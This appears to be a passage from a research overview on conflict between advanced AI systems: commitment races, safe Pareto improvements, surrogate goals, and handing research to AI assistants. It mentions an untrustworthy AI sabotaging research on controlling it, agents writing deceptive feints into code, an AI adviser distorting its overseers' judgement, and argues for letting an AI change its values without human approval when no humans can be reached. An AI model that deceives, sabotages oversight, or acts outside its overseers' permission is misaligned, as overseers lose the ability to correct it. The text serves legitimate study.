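Finally, a catastrophe could kill the people whose permission an AI needs to change its values. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to make such changes without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from its original goals. The developers could have prevented this, at little risk, by allowing that one change when the AI can't reach any humans.

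### Takeoff speed and the date of credible commitment

The value of early work depends on how far takeoff has progressed when AIs can first make commitments that their rivals can verify. The table compares two dates for each takeoff speed and addresses whether work done before takeoff could still change the outcome.

| | AIs can commit credibly from the start of takeoff | AIs can commit credibly only near the end |
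|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Yes, if developers have already put it into practice. Positions could become fixed within days or weeks, before anyone can correct a bad habit. | Possibly, through attitudes that AIs keep from the start of takeoff. By the time they can commit, they may understand bargaining far better than today's researchers. |
| **Slow takeoff** | Yes, and later work could too, until the first irreversible commitments. Small failures may give some warning. | Probably not by much. Later researchers have years to study the systems that matter, though a war could break out before AIs can make binding peace deals. |

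If commitment comes early, slow takeoff is less safe than it seems. The example with 200 useful units of work out of 1,000 falls in the cell for early commitment and slow takeoff. People would see AIs bargain over small stakes first, but good behaviour at that stage may be weak evidence of how the AIs will behave later. Leskelä observes that if stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. A rival's record in small trades is also a poor guide to how it would act in a dispute over everything it values.

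If commitment comes late, the case for early work on commitment races is weaker whether takeoff is fast or slow. A rapid shift in power could still lead to a preventive attack, but research on hasty commitments would not address that danger, which comes from too little ability to commit.

### Will the ability to commit come before good judgement?

The left-hand column is most worrying if AIs can bind themselves before they know when they should. For commitments made by mistake, such as a demand that an AI locks in because it never considered a safer alternative, early work is urgent only if AIs can bind themselves that soon. This is less clear for calculated risks. In the example with a 40% chance that the rival had committed, the blind demand was the better bet, and a wiser AI with the same beliefs and aims might have made it too. Early work would have to change the AI's incentives to prevent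 such a demand. Good judgement also doesn't help an AI that has lost its human overseers and lacks permission to act on that judgement.

The evidence on the ability to make commitments is mixed. One long-standing idea is that programs could make credible promises by reading each other's code. In a 2013 tournament, programs could read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Code analysis proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026).

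Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% accuracy when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. In another experiment, AI agents wrote their own programs after reading their opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code but did not score much better than their opponents.

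These results probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do. But a short script is far easier to check than a large neural network, and an error rate of 12% would be alarming in a dispute that could end in war. Leskelä suggests that early AI systems could be bad at making credible commitments even if they surpass people in other ways, and that their successors might improve by redesigning themselves to be transparent. Even a transparent AI might have secretly started something before it let others inspect it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that agents might change their code after an inspection. Cryptographic tools can help make promises binding, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that they also bring security risks. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that agents with commitment powers were not yet widespread.

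Simple commitments are easier to make credible, because an outsider can understand a weapon that fires when a sensor trips without understanding the AI that built it. Leskelä thinks such devices suit destructive threats but can't represent a complicated trade. For more complex commitments, cooperative promises may be easier to make credible than threats, because a partner who wants a deal will help verify it, while the target of a threat has good reason not to. AIs might therefore be able to make simple threats before they can make detailed peace agreements.

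People have already trusted automated weapons too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Hammond and colleagues report that the operators had a minute to override the system but decided to trust it. Competition could make overrides rarer, since a threat may be credible only if no human can call it off.

As for the AIs' own judgement, DiGiovanni reported in April 2026 that models at the time were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. That report is anecdotal, and more capable models have come out since. METR also found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that is bad at bargaining could still become powerful enough for its bargains to matter, through skill at programming or weapons design.

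Crude commitments seem likely to become possible before good judgement about using them develops, and reliable cooperative commitments may well come last. The dangerous period in between might last a few weeks in a fast takeoff and years in a slow one.

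## Can the problem be left to more capable AIs?

There are two reasons to think nobody needs to work on AI conflict now. AIs capable enough to wage a ruinous war may also be capable enough to avoid one. Even if they aren't, people could wait for AI assistants that do the research far faster than today's researchers can.

### When conflict work can make a difference

In 2022 Clifton, with Martin and DiGiovanni, set out two conditions that must both hold for technical work on conflict to matter:

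- AIs will not always avoid conflict, even when it destroys a lot of value.
- Intent alignment, the property of an AI system that it tries to do what its overseers want, is either not enough to prevent such conflict or not needed to reduce it.

The second condition is there because many more people already work on alignment than on reducing conflict. If alignment were both sufficient and necessary for avoiding conflict, anyone worried about conflict should work on alignment instead. But conflict work can help even when alignment succeeds, if alignment is insufficient, or even when it fails, if alignment is unnecessary.

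The conditions concern conflict that none of the AIs' overseers would endorse on reflection. Better bargaining methods can't do much about a leader who orders an obedient AI to start an unjustified war. The conditions are also weak, since they could hold even if alignment research were the better way to prevent conflict.

### Would capable AIs avoid fighting?

Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. Game theory gives it some support. In the earlier example, an AI didn't know whether its rival would lose 5 or 20 units by fighting. A rival that can prove its costs will do so when they are low, because this gets it a better offer. The first AI can then treat silence as a sign of high costs, so the uncertainty disappears without anyone forcing the rival to reveal its costs.

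This fails if the proof would also expose a weakness. An AI could then disclose its strength only if the other side first commits to a particular deal and to not exploiting what it learns. Clifton notes that agents who can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have a peaceful equilibrium available, a set of strategies that avoids the fight and that no agent gains by abandoning alone.

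AIs may not have these abilities early in takeoff, when they could already do great damage. Some limits on these abilities could also be permanent. Clifton imagines two vast AI civilisations whose willingness to fight depends on so many factors that the only way to discover it is to run resource-intensive simulations of what they would do. Neither could easily prove its intentions, even if it were honest.

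Even perfect disclosure doesn't rule out incompatible demands. Two AIs could agree in advance to settle any clash through a second round of bargaining, and any clash in that round through a third. That would help, but they may disagree about the rules of the later rounds. Finally, a spiteful AI may not want to make peace even if it can.

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. AIs or people could rule them out by mistake, or conflict could break out before anyone puts them in place. The remaining risk may still be worth working on. If AIs would avoid catastrophic conflict in 95 cases out of 100, work that raises the number to 96 removes a fifth of the risk.

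The hypothesis is therefore more convincing for mature AIs than for the first AIs that can fight. It is a good reason to work less on problems that only mature AIs will face.

### Is alignment enough?

An aligned AI should check with its overseers before it does anything irreversible. It would start a war they would not endorse only if it either lacked some skill that cooperation requires or misunderstood what they want, and consultation also failed to catch the mistake.

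An AI and its overseers can misunderstand each other even if they talk constantly. The AI might know exactly how bad its overseers think a war would be, but not how they want it to reason about threats. The overseers may never have thought about that question themselves.

Consultation could fail because a catastrophe has killed the overseers or cut them off, or because the AI has inadvertently distorted their judgement. Suppose an AI adviser treats every concession as weakness, and a government follows its advice for two years. When the AI then requests permission to issue an ultimatum, officials may approve one they would have rejected at the start.

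Third, the AI might ask its overseers too late. Developers might already have settled on a design that can't reveal its plans to rivals or make binding promises, perhaps because it is cheaper or slightly more capable. The overseers would be available in a later crisis, but the two sides might no longer be able to reach a peaceful settlement they could both trust.

A wise enough AI would warn its developers about all three dangers long before a crisis. So alignment is most likely to fall short while AIs are obedient and powerful but not yet good at foreseeing such problems. The case of the late question seems the most worrying, because it requires only an ordinary engineering decision by people who weren't thinking about bargaining.

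Some of the benefits may also be possible without alignment. Developers who fail to give an AI the right goals might still keep it from becoming spiteful, for example by not rewarding it for beating its rivals. A takeover by a misaligned AI would still be a disaster, but whether it was inclined toward conflict would matter a great deal to anyone trying to prevent threats of mass suffering.

### The case for waiting

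Deferral means leaving a question to later researchers or AI assistants who could answer it better or faster. Its proponents accept that AIs may not bargain well by default, but argue that aligned assistants can do the conflict research if alignment succeeds, and that there is little hope of shaping the future anyway if it fails.

*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, a short post, replies that if future AI assistants make today's conflict research pointless, they should make much of today's alignment research pointless too. OpenAI's alignment team planned mainly to delegate alignment work to AIs, and Anthropic planned partly to do the same. The post accepts that alignment work is still more likely to make a difference to alignment than conflict research is to conflict, but argues that the gap is overstated.

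This reply shows only that people should treat the two fields alike, so someone could accept it and discount both, as one reader of the post does. One difference between the fields also favours deferring conflict research. An untrustworthy AI has an obvious reason to sabotage research on how to control it, but DiGiovanni points out that it has no clear reason to sabotage research on safe Pareto improvements, which are supposed to benefit every party. People might therefore be able to use AI assistants for this work before they can trust them with alignment.

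The stronger arguments against waiting are about what AI assistants will need from people. Researchers who have never done conflict research will struggle to recognise good work by an AI and will have no good examples to train it on. Early research also shows how hard the problem is, which could affect whether people should deploy certain AIs. The first assistants will help shape their successors, so errors in their attitudes to bargaining could spread. Better values alone may not prevent this, because two AIs with the same values can bargain differently if they hold different beliefs or follow different decision theories.

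Clifton proposes a manual telling the overseers of aligned AIs what kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage, discourage or forbid. The manual would only need to keep early AIs and their overseers from making a catastrophic commitment, or from reasoning their way into a position with no good options, while they work on the unsolved problems in bargaining theory.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept much of the case for deferral. They recommend that researchers give low priority to questions they could probably defer, and spend more time working out how to use aligned assistants to reduce the risk of conflict. They add that AIs might become irreversibly misaligned before they can contribute much to the research, so waiting for their help could be a mistake.

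### Preparing to hand the research over

The Center on Long-Term Risk has turned this advice into a programme. The third part of DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda covers delegating research on safe Pareto improvements to AI assistants. DiGiovanni anticipates two obstacles. People may not know which tasks they can trust an AI to do, since errors in conceptual work are hard to spot quickly. The assistants may also lack the specialised data and tools they need.

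To deal with the first obstacle, the centre is building a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that it can give to each new model. One task is to find where a complicated document uses a concept carelessly, for example by mixing up different meanings of "what you would have done without the agreement". Others are to separate important objections from ones that only sound good, prove results in mathematical models of bargaining, and assess the work of other models or people. Models also have to reproduce results that the centre has not published, which they can't recall from their training data.

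The scores should show which tasks an AI can do alone and, for other tasks, at which steps it should check in with a person. The centre plans to keep the benchmark private for now because AI companies could train their models to do well on it. Better conceptual reasoning might speed up AI development in general as well as research on conflict.

For the second obstacle, researchers will save examples from their work with current models, including useful exchanges, instructions that led to good results, and arguments that look convincing but contain a subtle flaw. They will also write down what makes a piece of research good and compile questions that are narrow enough to delegate. "How should AIs bargain?" is too broad, but an assistant could attempt "Does this proof still hold if one side commits first?" and a person could check the answer.

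Much of this could become obsolete if better models don't need it. DiGiovanni's answer is to practise with current AIs and concentrate on the parts of the process that better models won't fix. A more capable model may write better proofs, for example, but researchers will still have to tell it which unpublished arguments they rejected and why.

### How good are the assistants now?

DiGiovanni writes that models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, but that they help with some conceptual tasks and the range of such tasks may soon grow quickly.

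Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested a closely related skill. They collected 951 critiques of positions in areas such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, had experts rate how good each critique was, and then asked models to rate the same critiques. People can often agree on whether a particular objection to utilitarianism is any good, even if they never agree on whether utilitarianism is true.

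One position in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because that premise only describes what someone believes, and the moral claim enters through the second premise. Three experts gave the critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

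This was one of the model's largest errors, but Cooper and colleagues say models fairly typically failed this way, by reaching a conclusion without much thought. They measured how often models ranked two critiques in the wrong order, giving more weight to worse mistakes. The best model had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers' best guess was that companies train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over well.

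Models have improved since. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an enlarged version of that dataset with two other tests. One checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve copies of oneself or accurate predictions of one's behaviour.

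The index gives 60% of the weight to judging arguments and 20% to each of the other two tests. A perfect judge would score only about 85 on the arguments, because the experts' own ratings are noisy, so the highest realistic total is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the ceiling on judging arguments in about a year.

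Models already score close to the maximum on the decision theory questions. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, while random guessing would get 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. This is encouraging for conflict research because bargaining theory often deals with agents that can predict or copy one another. But the score covers only the 407 questions with objectively correct answers. The index leaves out another 130 questions, which ask which decision theory a model favours, because experts disagree about the answers. Those preferences matter because an AI could understand every theory perfectly and still adopt one that makes conflict more likely.

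The index also doesn't test original research. An assistant that can recognise a bad objection may be unable to think of a good one, or to notice that a whole approach rests on a mistaken assumption. DiGiovanni's remark is probably becoming outdated as a description of how well models judge arguments. The centre's benchmark would be much better evidence of how well models do open research on safe Pareto improvements than either the remark or the index.

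### More labour, less time

Leaving the problem to more capable AIs makes the most sense in a slow takeoff. AI assistants would become good at conceptual research years before the most powerful AIs arrived, and people would have time to check the assistants' work and act on it. The main exception is a slow takeoff in which AIs can make irreversible commitments early.

A fast takeoff provides an enormous amount of AI labour over a much shorter period. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI doesn't rapidly improve itself. They argue that people can't always delegate the resulting problems to future AIs, because hard-to-reverse decisions would come in quick succession, some of them before the best AI assistants are available.

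Human checking could become the bottleneck. In the 2025 study, experts needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At ten minutes each, one expert working six hours a day can rate 36 a day, and a team of ten can rate 360. Suppose assistants produce 300,000 short arguments about bargaining during takeoff. If takeoff lasts 30 days, the team can check 10,800 of them, or less than 4%. If it lasts five years, with 250 working days a year, the team can check all of them, since it has time for 450,000.

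AIs could do some of the checking. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model that became better at rating unfamiliar critiques after simple extra training on the experts' ratings. It improved mostly at spotting weak critiques, many of them written by AI. If such a judge correctly discarded 90% of the 300,000 arguments, the team could check more than a third of the remaining 30,000 in a month. But the judge's training would have helped least with those remaining arguments, and a convincing argument with a subtle flaw is more dangerous than an obviously bad one.

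Putting research into practice takes time too. A company may have to retrain a model, and two governments may have to agree on how to inspect each other's systems. Faster research doesn't shorten these steps by the same factor.

Whether the problem can be left to more capable AIs depends largely on whether assistants become good at conceptual work before AI becomes dangerous. Cooper and colleagues consider this a major factor in whether people will deal with the risks in time, so they want to improve conceptual reasoning selectively. They roughly estimate that AI will become good at judging arguments in the second half of 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to make the best human AI researchers unnecessary in the same year. If both are right, good assistants might arrive only months before AI becomes dangerous, or slightly too late.

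A fast takeoff therefore makes it more valuable to prepare examples, standards and precise questions in advance, because people would have no time to develop them once the assistants were ready. Not all theory becomes more valuable to prepare early, because an assistant could produce a long proof in an afternoon and a computer could check it.

### Which questions can wait?

A question can wait if AI assistants will be able to answer it early enough for people to check the answer and act on it while it is still useful. Suppose that in twelve months a developer will finalize its rules for training a powerful model, and that checking an answer and persuading the developer would take four months. Assistants would then have to answer within eight months. If there is a 50% chance that they will, waiting has a 50% chance of missing the deadline. How much that matters depends on how much harm a missed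 deadline would do and whether anyone could repair it later.

Questions about how to train, instruct or check the assistants themselves can't wait for those assistants. Here is how the test might sort some examples:

| Question | When to work on it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should rules against an AI changing its own values include an exception for surrogate goals? | Now | Developers may fix such rules before good assistants exist, and a war could make them impossible to change. |
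| Must an AI adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment? | Now | If so, an early commitment could close off the option. |
| What distinguishes a good argument about bargaining from a plausible but flawed one? | Now | People need this to train assistants and check their work. |
| Does a known result still hold in a more general mathematical model? | Later, unless an early decision depends on it | Assistants can attempt the proof, and checking it is comparatively easy. |
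| How could two distant AI civilisations verify each other's willingness to fight? | Later | Nobody has to act on the answer for a long time. |

Some questions can be only partly left to more capable AIs. DiGiovanni lists the effect of AIs' attitudes to decision theory among the questions to delegate because they are less urgent or harder to make progress on than others. A complete theory of that effect can probably wait, but companies are already training models that have such attitudes, and later AIs may inherit them. Someone should find out now which attitudes are clearly dangerous, even if explaining exactly why can be left to the assistants.

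## What can bargaining theory settle in advance?

Bargaining theory depends less on current models than other conflict-reduction work does. The leading example is research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). DiGiovanni considers SPIs unusually robust because two AIs can benefit from one without agreeing on what is fair or giving up bargaining power.

### A change that is safe whatever the AIs were going to do

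Suppose Alice and Bob are again choosing programs for bargaining over 100 units of computing power. Write *p* for the pair of programs and *U*(*p*) for the resulting payoffs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines an SPI as a transformation *f* for which *U*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*(*p*) for every party and every possible *p*, with a strict gain for at least one party in at least one case. An SPI leaves neither AI worse off, whichever programs they would have chosen, so nobody has to predict that choice.

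Agreeing to split everything evenly fails this test. If Alice would have demanded 60 units and Bob would have settled for 40, an even split gives her 10 fewer. She will refuse it if she expects Bob to give way. Even if she doesn't, she has a reason to pretend she does.

A simulated fight passes the test. Alice and Bob make the demands they were already going to make, but promise that if the demands clash, they will simulate the war and honour the result instead of fighting. A real war leaves each of them 20 units worse off. Suppose the simulation leaves each of them 2 units worse off and gives the same odds as a real war.

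| What the AIs would have done | Real war if demands clash | Simulated war if demands clash |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demands 60, Bob accepts 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Both demand 60, even odds in a war | 30 and 30 | 48 and 48 |
| Both demand 60, Alice has a 70% chance of winning | 50 and 10 | 68 and 28 |

Each AI gains 18 units whenever they would have fought, whatever the odds, and loses nothing when they would have made a deal.

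A renegotiation program behaves as the original program would unless conflict follows and the other side also renegotiates. In that case, it proposes a better fallback and accepts it if the two proposals match. The fallback can still be bad, as long as it is better than the original conflict. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands a 50% share of a successor's values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. After renegotiation, both keep their original demands and still try to seize control from each other, but the second AI doesn't trigger the device.

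### Deflecting threats with a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal changes what a threat would destroy. Suppose Bob threatens to wreck a data centre worth 40 units to Alice's owners unless she pays him 10. She pays 70% of the time, and when she refuses, carrying out the threat costs him 5. Alice's developers then build a successor that also cares about an empty warehouse of no value to anyone else. Demolishing the warehouse would cost Bob 4.

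If the successor is as likely to pay to save the warehouse as to save the data centre, Bob does better by threatening the warehouse. He expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8 units, compared with 5.5 from threatening the data centre. The owners' expected loss falls from 19 units to 7, because nothing they value is destroyed if the negotiation fails.

This works only if the successor gives in to threats against the warehouse as often as it would to threats against the data centre. If it gives in only half the time to save the warehouse, Bob expects 3 units from threatening it and goes back to threatening the data centre. If it gives in 90% of the time, he expects 8.6, so threats become more profitable and Alice's owners can expect more of them. DiGiovanni requires the target to be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real threat that would leave the threatener slightly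 worse off if carried out. If the threatener can't be sure that the target will treat both alike, a bigger difference in what the threatener would lose can make up for the risk.

An AI doesn't need to change its goals broadly to do this, since a policy for responding to certain threats would be enough. Whether developers can train a lasting policy of this kind is a separate, practical question.

### What researchers have proved

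The first formal results were about people who send representatives to bargain for them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) asked whether these people could do better than telling each representative to play as well as it can. In one of their examples, each representative chooses whether to make a demand and whether to use harsh or mild means. A side that uses mild means against a harsh rival loses 5 units, so both use harsh means by default. If both then make the demand, each side loses 3 units.

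The two sides can jointly tell their representatives to use only mild means but to treat a mild clash as if each side lost 3 units. The representatives then have the same incentives as before, but a clash leaves each side with a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 3. The proof assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the rival does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs.

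This scheme requires each side to confirm that the other's representative is following the altered instructions, which may be impossible with an opaque AI or a human leader. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that outsiders can check afterwards by watching what the parties do. Courts or the threat of a bad reputation could enforce such promises.

The paper's main example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2, and if both send their navies, each gets −10. Each country may expect to get 5, but no available agreement is worth more than 7 in total, so no fixed deal would satisfy both.

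The countries can instead play a "token game". They first promise to carry out a lottery over real actions for each possible pair of answers. Each then writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The lotteries turn a payoff of *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so 5 stays at 5, 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2 and −10 becomes −4. (The paper's table has −5.5 instead of −4, which doesn't fit the formula but would still be better than −10.) Since the lotteries only rescale and shift the payoffs, the countries should write down whatever they would otherwise have done.

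Token games can't help Alice and Bob in the same way. A 60–40 split and a 40–60 split both use all 100 units, so changing either would leave someone with less. The formula must therefore leave both 60 and 40 unchanged, and a straight-line formula that leaves two values unchanged leaves every value unchanged, including the value of war. Making only war less harmful would break the rule that incentives stay the same, because the AIs might change their demands if they feared war less.

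Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, offer a way around this by bringing in an outsider. Applied to Alice and Bob, it would work like this:

1. The AIs promise that if both demand 60 units, they will not fight. They will divide the 100 units peacefully, pay 40 to whoever holds a certain contract and keep 30 each, which is what they would have expected from war.
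2. They sell the contract before they bargain. A buyer who thinks there is a 25% chance of a clash should be willing to pay up to 10 units.
3. They share the proceeds, so each gains up to 5 units whatever happens next.

The AIs don't go to war, but a clash still leaves them as badly off as it did before. The scheme works only if the buyer has no influence over the bargaining and the AIs have made no earlier commitments that raise the contract's price. It seems better suited to companies' trading agents than to the world's most powerful AIs, because an outsider may be unable to make those AIs pay.

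The 2026 paper also tests how often SPIs exist in random two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made SPIs much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. But the payoffs were random numbers, so the results are weak evidence of how many real disputes allow an SPI.

### Would each AI choose one on its own?

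A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) benefits everyone if everyone adopts it, but an AI might still prefer not to adopt it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé examine AIs that choose their programs separately, can read each other's programs, and maximise expected utility given their own beliefs. In their method, each AI lists the fallbacks it would accept if the demands clash, and the AIs take one of the best options on both lists. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each AI is willing to use a program that guarantees it at least the payoff it would get from the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if no side can do better without another doing worse.

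This guarantee can be weak. In the dispute over computing power, Alice's worst efficient outcome is that Bob gets all 100 units, so the theorem guarantees her only 0, which is less than the 30 she expects from a war. If war cost each side 80 units instead of 20, each would expect −30, and the theorem would raise that to 0. The result could therefore prevent mutual destruction but not an ordinary wasteful war. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee is possible under the same assumptions, because AIs with certain beliefs would barely improve on this minimum even after many rounds of renegotiation. The minimum still matters most to someone mainly worried about the very worst outcomes.

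The theorem also assumes that no AI expects others to punish it for adding fallbacks to its list. *Update for readers*, a plainer account of the result, revised in July 2026, describes the assumptions about beliefs as arguably strong. Lukas Finnveden found a more specific problem in how the paper defines the programs. Alice offers her fallback to anyone who renegotiates, so Bob has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The proposed fix is for Alice to withdraw the offer from anyone who does this. DiGiovanni thinks the fix looks straightforward but has not confirmed that it works.

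#### Higher demands

Making conflict less destructive may encourage AIs to demand more. In the earlier example, Alice did better by looking before she chose her demand if there was more than a 50% chance that Bob had committed to demanding 60 units. With a simulated war, demanding 60 without looking is always better for her. She gets 48 units instead of 40 if Bob has committed to 60, and 60 instead of 50 if he has not.

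This could make the SPI a bad deal for Bob. Suppose he has committed to 60, and without the SPI Alice would have looked at his commitment and accepted 40. If he agrees to simulate any war, she demands 60 as well and he expects only 48. The agreement still meets the definition of an SPI, which compares outcomes for the same original programs, but it has changed which program Alice chooses.

Bob can protect himself by agreeing only if Alice's policy has "participation independence", meaning her demands are the same as they would be if he had not taken part. He then loses nothing by taking part. Some researchers think a stricter condition also matters. Under "foreknowledge independence", Alice's demands must be the same as if she had known, before setting them, that Bob would not take part.

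Alice can meet the weaker condition without meeting the stricter one. She might demand 60 whether or not Bob takes part, but only because she expected him to. Had she known he would refuse, she would have demanded 50. If Bob does refuse, the higher demand she made in hope of a less destructive war makes a real war more likely. DiGiovanni says that the exact argument for the stricter condition is unclear and that nobody has established whether the condition is necessary.

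#### Looking weak, and wanting different SPIs

Alice may also worry that rivals who refuse to use SPIs will see her willingness to use one as a sign of weakness and bargain harder against her. She can address this by offering the SPI only to rivals who don't bargain harder in response. This works if rivals read her program closely. But they may avoid doing so for fear of being exploited, and respond only to the fact that she uses SPIs. An AI might also refuse an SPI to look aggressive.

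Even two willing AIs may want different SPIs. Suppose Alice and Bob both demand 60 units and Alice has a 60% chance of winning a war, so they expect 40 and 20 units from fighting. They would expect 58 and 38 from a simulated war, and 50 each from a coin toss for the whole prize. Both AIs prefer either option to war, but Alice prefers the simulation and Bob prefers the coin toss. If each insists on its favourite, they fight. Proposing several acceptable fallbacks makes a match more likely, but still leaves some reason to hold out for a better one. Payments can make the choice harder, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in their random games, because payments give the players another way to redistribute the gains.

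### Could an early mistake rule SPIs out?

The case for doing this theory soon is that AIs or their developers might lose the option to use SPIs before anyone understands them properly. DiGiovanni calls this lock-out and distinguishes two forms. An AI may lose the means to use SPIs, as in the earlier example of a ban on changing its own values that leaves it unable to adopt a surrogate goal after a war. Or it may keep the means, but its rivals may lose their reason to cooperate.

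Surrogate goals may be especially vulnerable to being adopted too late. Suppose a developer plans to give its AI a surrogate goal next year, but commits the AI this year to demanding 90 units. The developer can be reckless in setting that demand because future threats will target something it doesn't care about. Its rivals can see this, which gives them a reason not to redirect their threats. If the AI adopts the surrogate goal before the demands are set, whoever sets them will care about what is being threatened and will have no reason to inflate them.

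The same problem could arise without any formal demand. Oesterheld, whom DiGiovanni quotes, worries that someone who expects to give an AI surrogate goals in twenty years will make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train AI systems. The order of decisions would then matter to developers well before their AIs can bargain over anything important.

However, lock-out may be unlikely. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself expects AIs to use SPIs by default, so early work matters only where they otherwise would not. In some of those cases, AIs may face general pressure to commit first, which SPI theory might do little to relieve. In others, an AI might avoid the mistake once it learned that SPIs exist, which would take a good explanation but little new research.

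The theoretical justification for SPIs also has what Oesterheld calls a gap. In the setting with representatives, an SPI is better for both sides than giving honest instructions. But this doesn't show that it is better than a country's other choices, such as telling its representative to care only about winning.

One way to close the gap is to find a transformation that improves on every program an AI might choose, including very aggressive ones. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try this, so their success depends on the same contested assumptions about beliefs. Another way is to separate the decisions by adopting the surrogate goal first and choosing all other commitments afterwards.

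The gap makes it less certain that AIs will use SPIs by default, which is a reason to work on them. But it also raises the chance that sensible AIs will reject SPIs however much work people do, so the gap is worth studying before anyone asks developers to do a lot of work. Precautions that keep the option of using SPIs open and take little effort are easier to justify, since little is lost if SPIs turn out to be useless.

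### Which questions are urgent?

A theoretical question is urgent if its answer could change what a developer does in the next few years. By that standard, the 2026 agenda contains several urgent questions about when AIs would choose SPIs and what could stop them.

**Does it matter who commits first?** The existing theorem assumes the AIs choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting the core argument doesn't need this assumption, but this still has to be checked. If SPIs are harder to agree on once one side has committed, a developer that waits to see what its rivals do could miss the chance to agree on one.

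**Which kind of independence do rivals need to see?** If participation independence is enough, a developer has to show that its AI's demands don't depend on whether a rival takes part. If rivals need to see foreknowledge independence, developers could have to plan much more carefully, because they would have to keep the expectation of an SPI from influencing earlier bargaining decisions. They would also need to know which of those decisions to leave to a successor that already has a surrogate goal.

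The theorem requires each AI to check how the other would have behaved in circumstances that never arose. This seems far beyond what anyone can do with a large neural network. A surrogate goal might require less checking, if rivals only had to confirm that the AI has the new goal and full control over the bargaining. In that case, surrogate goals would be a better choice for early AIs, and their timing would become a priority.

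The centre also plans to collect scenarios in which AIs or developers lose the option to use SPIs, and to turn these scenarios into a short checklist. It would use the findings, along with examples from tests of how current models reason about SPIs, to persuade technical staff at AI companies to take easy precautions, such as including good explanations of SPIs in training data. Another precaution could be a clause in a model specification.

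Other questions can wait. Sauerberg and Oesterheld showed that deciding whether any SPI can be reached by giving up some of one's options is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also found fast methods for many token games. These results are useful for designing negotiation systems, but no developer has to act on a more precise version of them soon. Developers also don't need to know soon exactly which beliefs would lead AIs to waste nothing.

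The case for working now on repairing the theorem that Finnveden criticised is borderline. An AI assistant might manage the proof, but the best existing argument that AIs would individually choose SPIs depends on the theorem, and people need to know how far they can rely on that argument before they recommend anything that takes a lot of money or effort. Even a perfect proof would not show whether real AIs hold the beliefs it assumes.

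These priorities may change. DiGiovanni's "2027 SPI agenda plans", listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, are still subject to expert feedback, and DiGiovanni would not be surprised if the centre revised them.

In a fast takeoff, if we learned a month late that surrogate goals have to come first, AIs would already have locked in their demands.

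## What have tests of language models' bargaining found?

Researchers have tested how language models bargain in abstract games, shared workplaces and simulated crises, because theory can show which ways of bargaining would avoid disaster but not how real AIs will bargain. The results depend heavily on the goals the researchers give the models.

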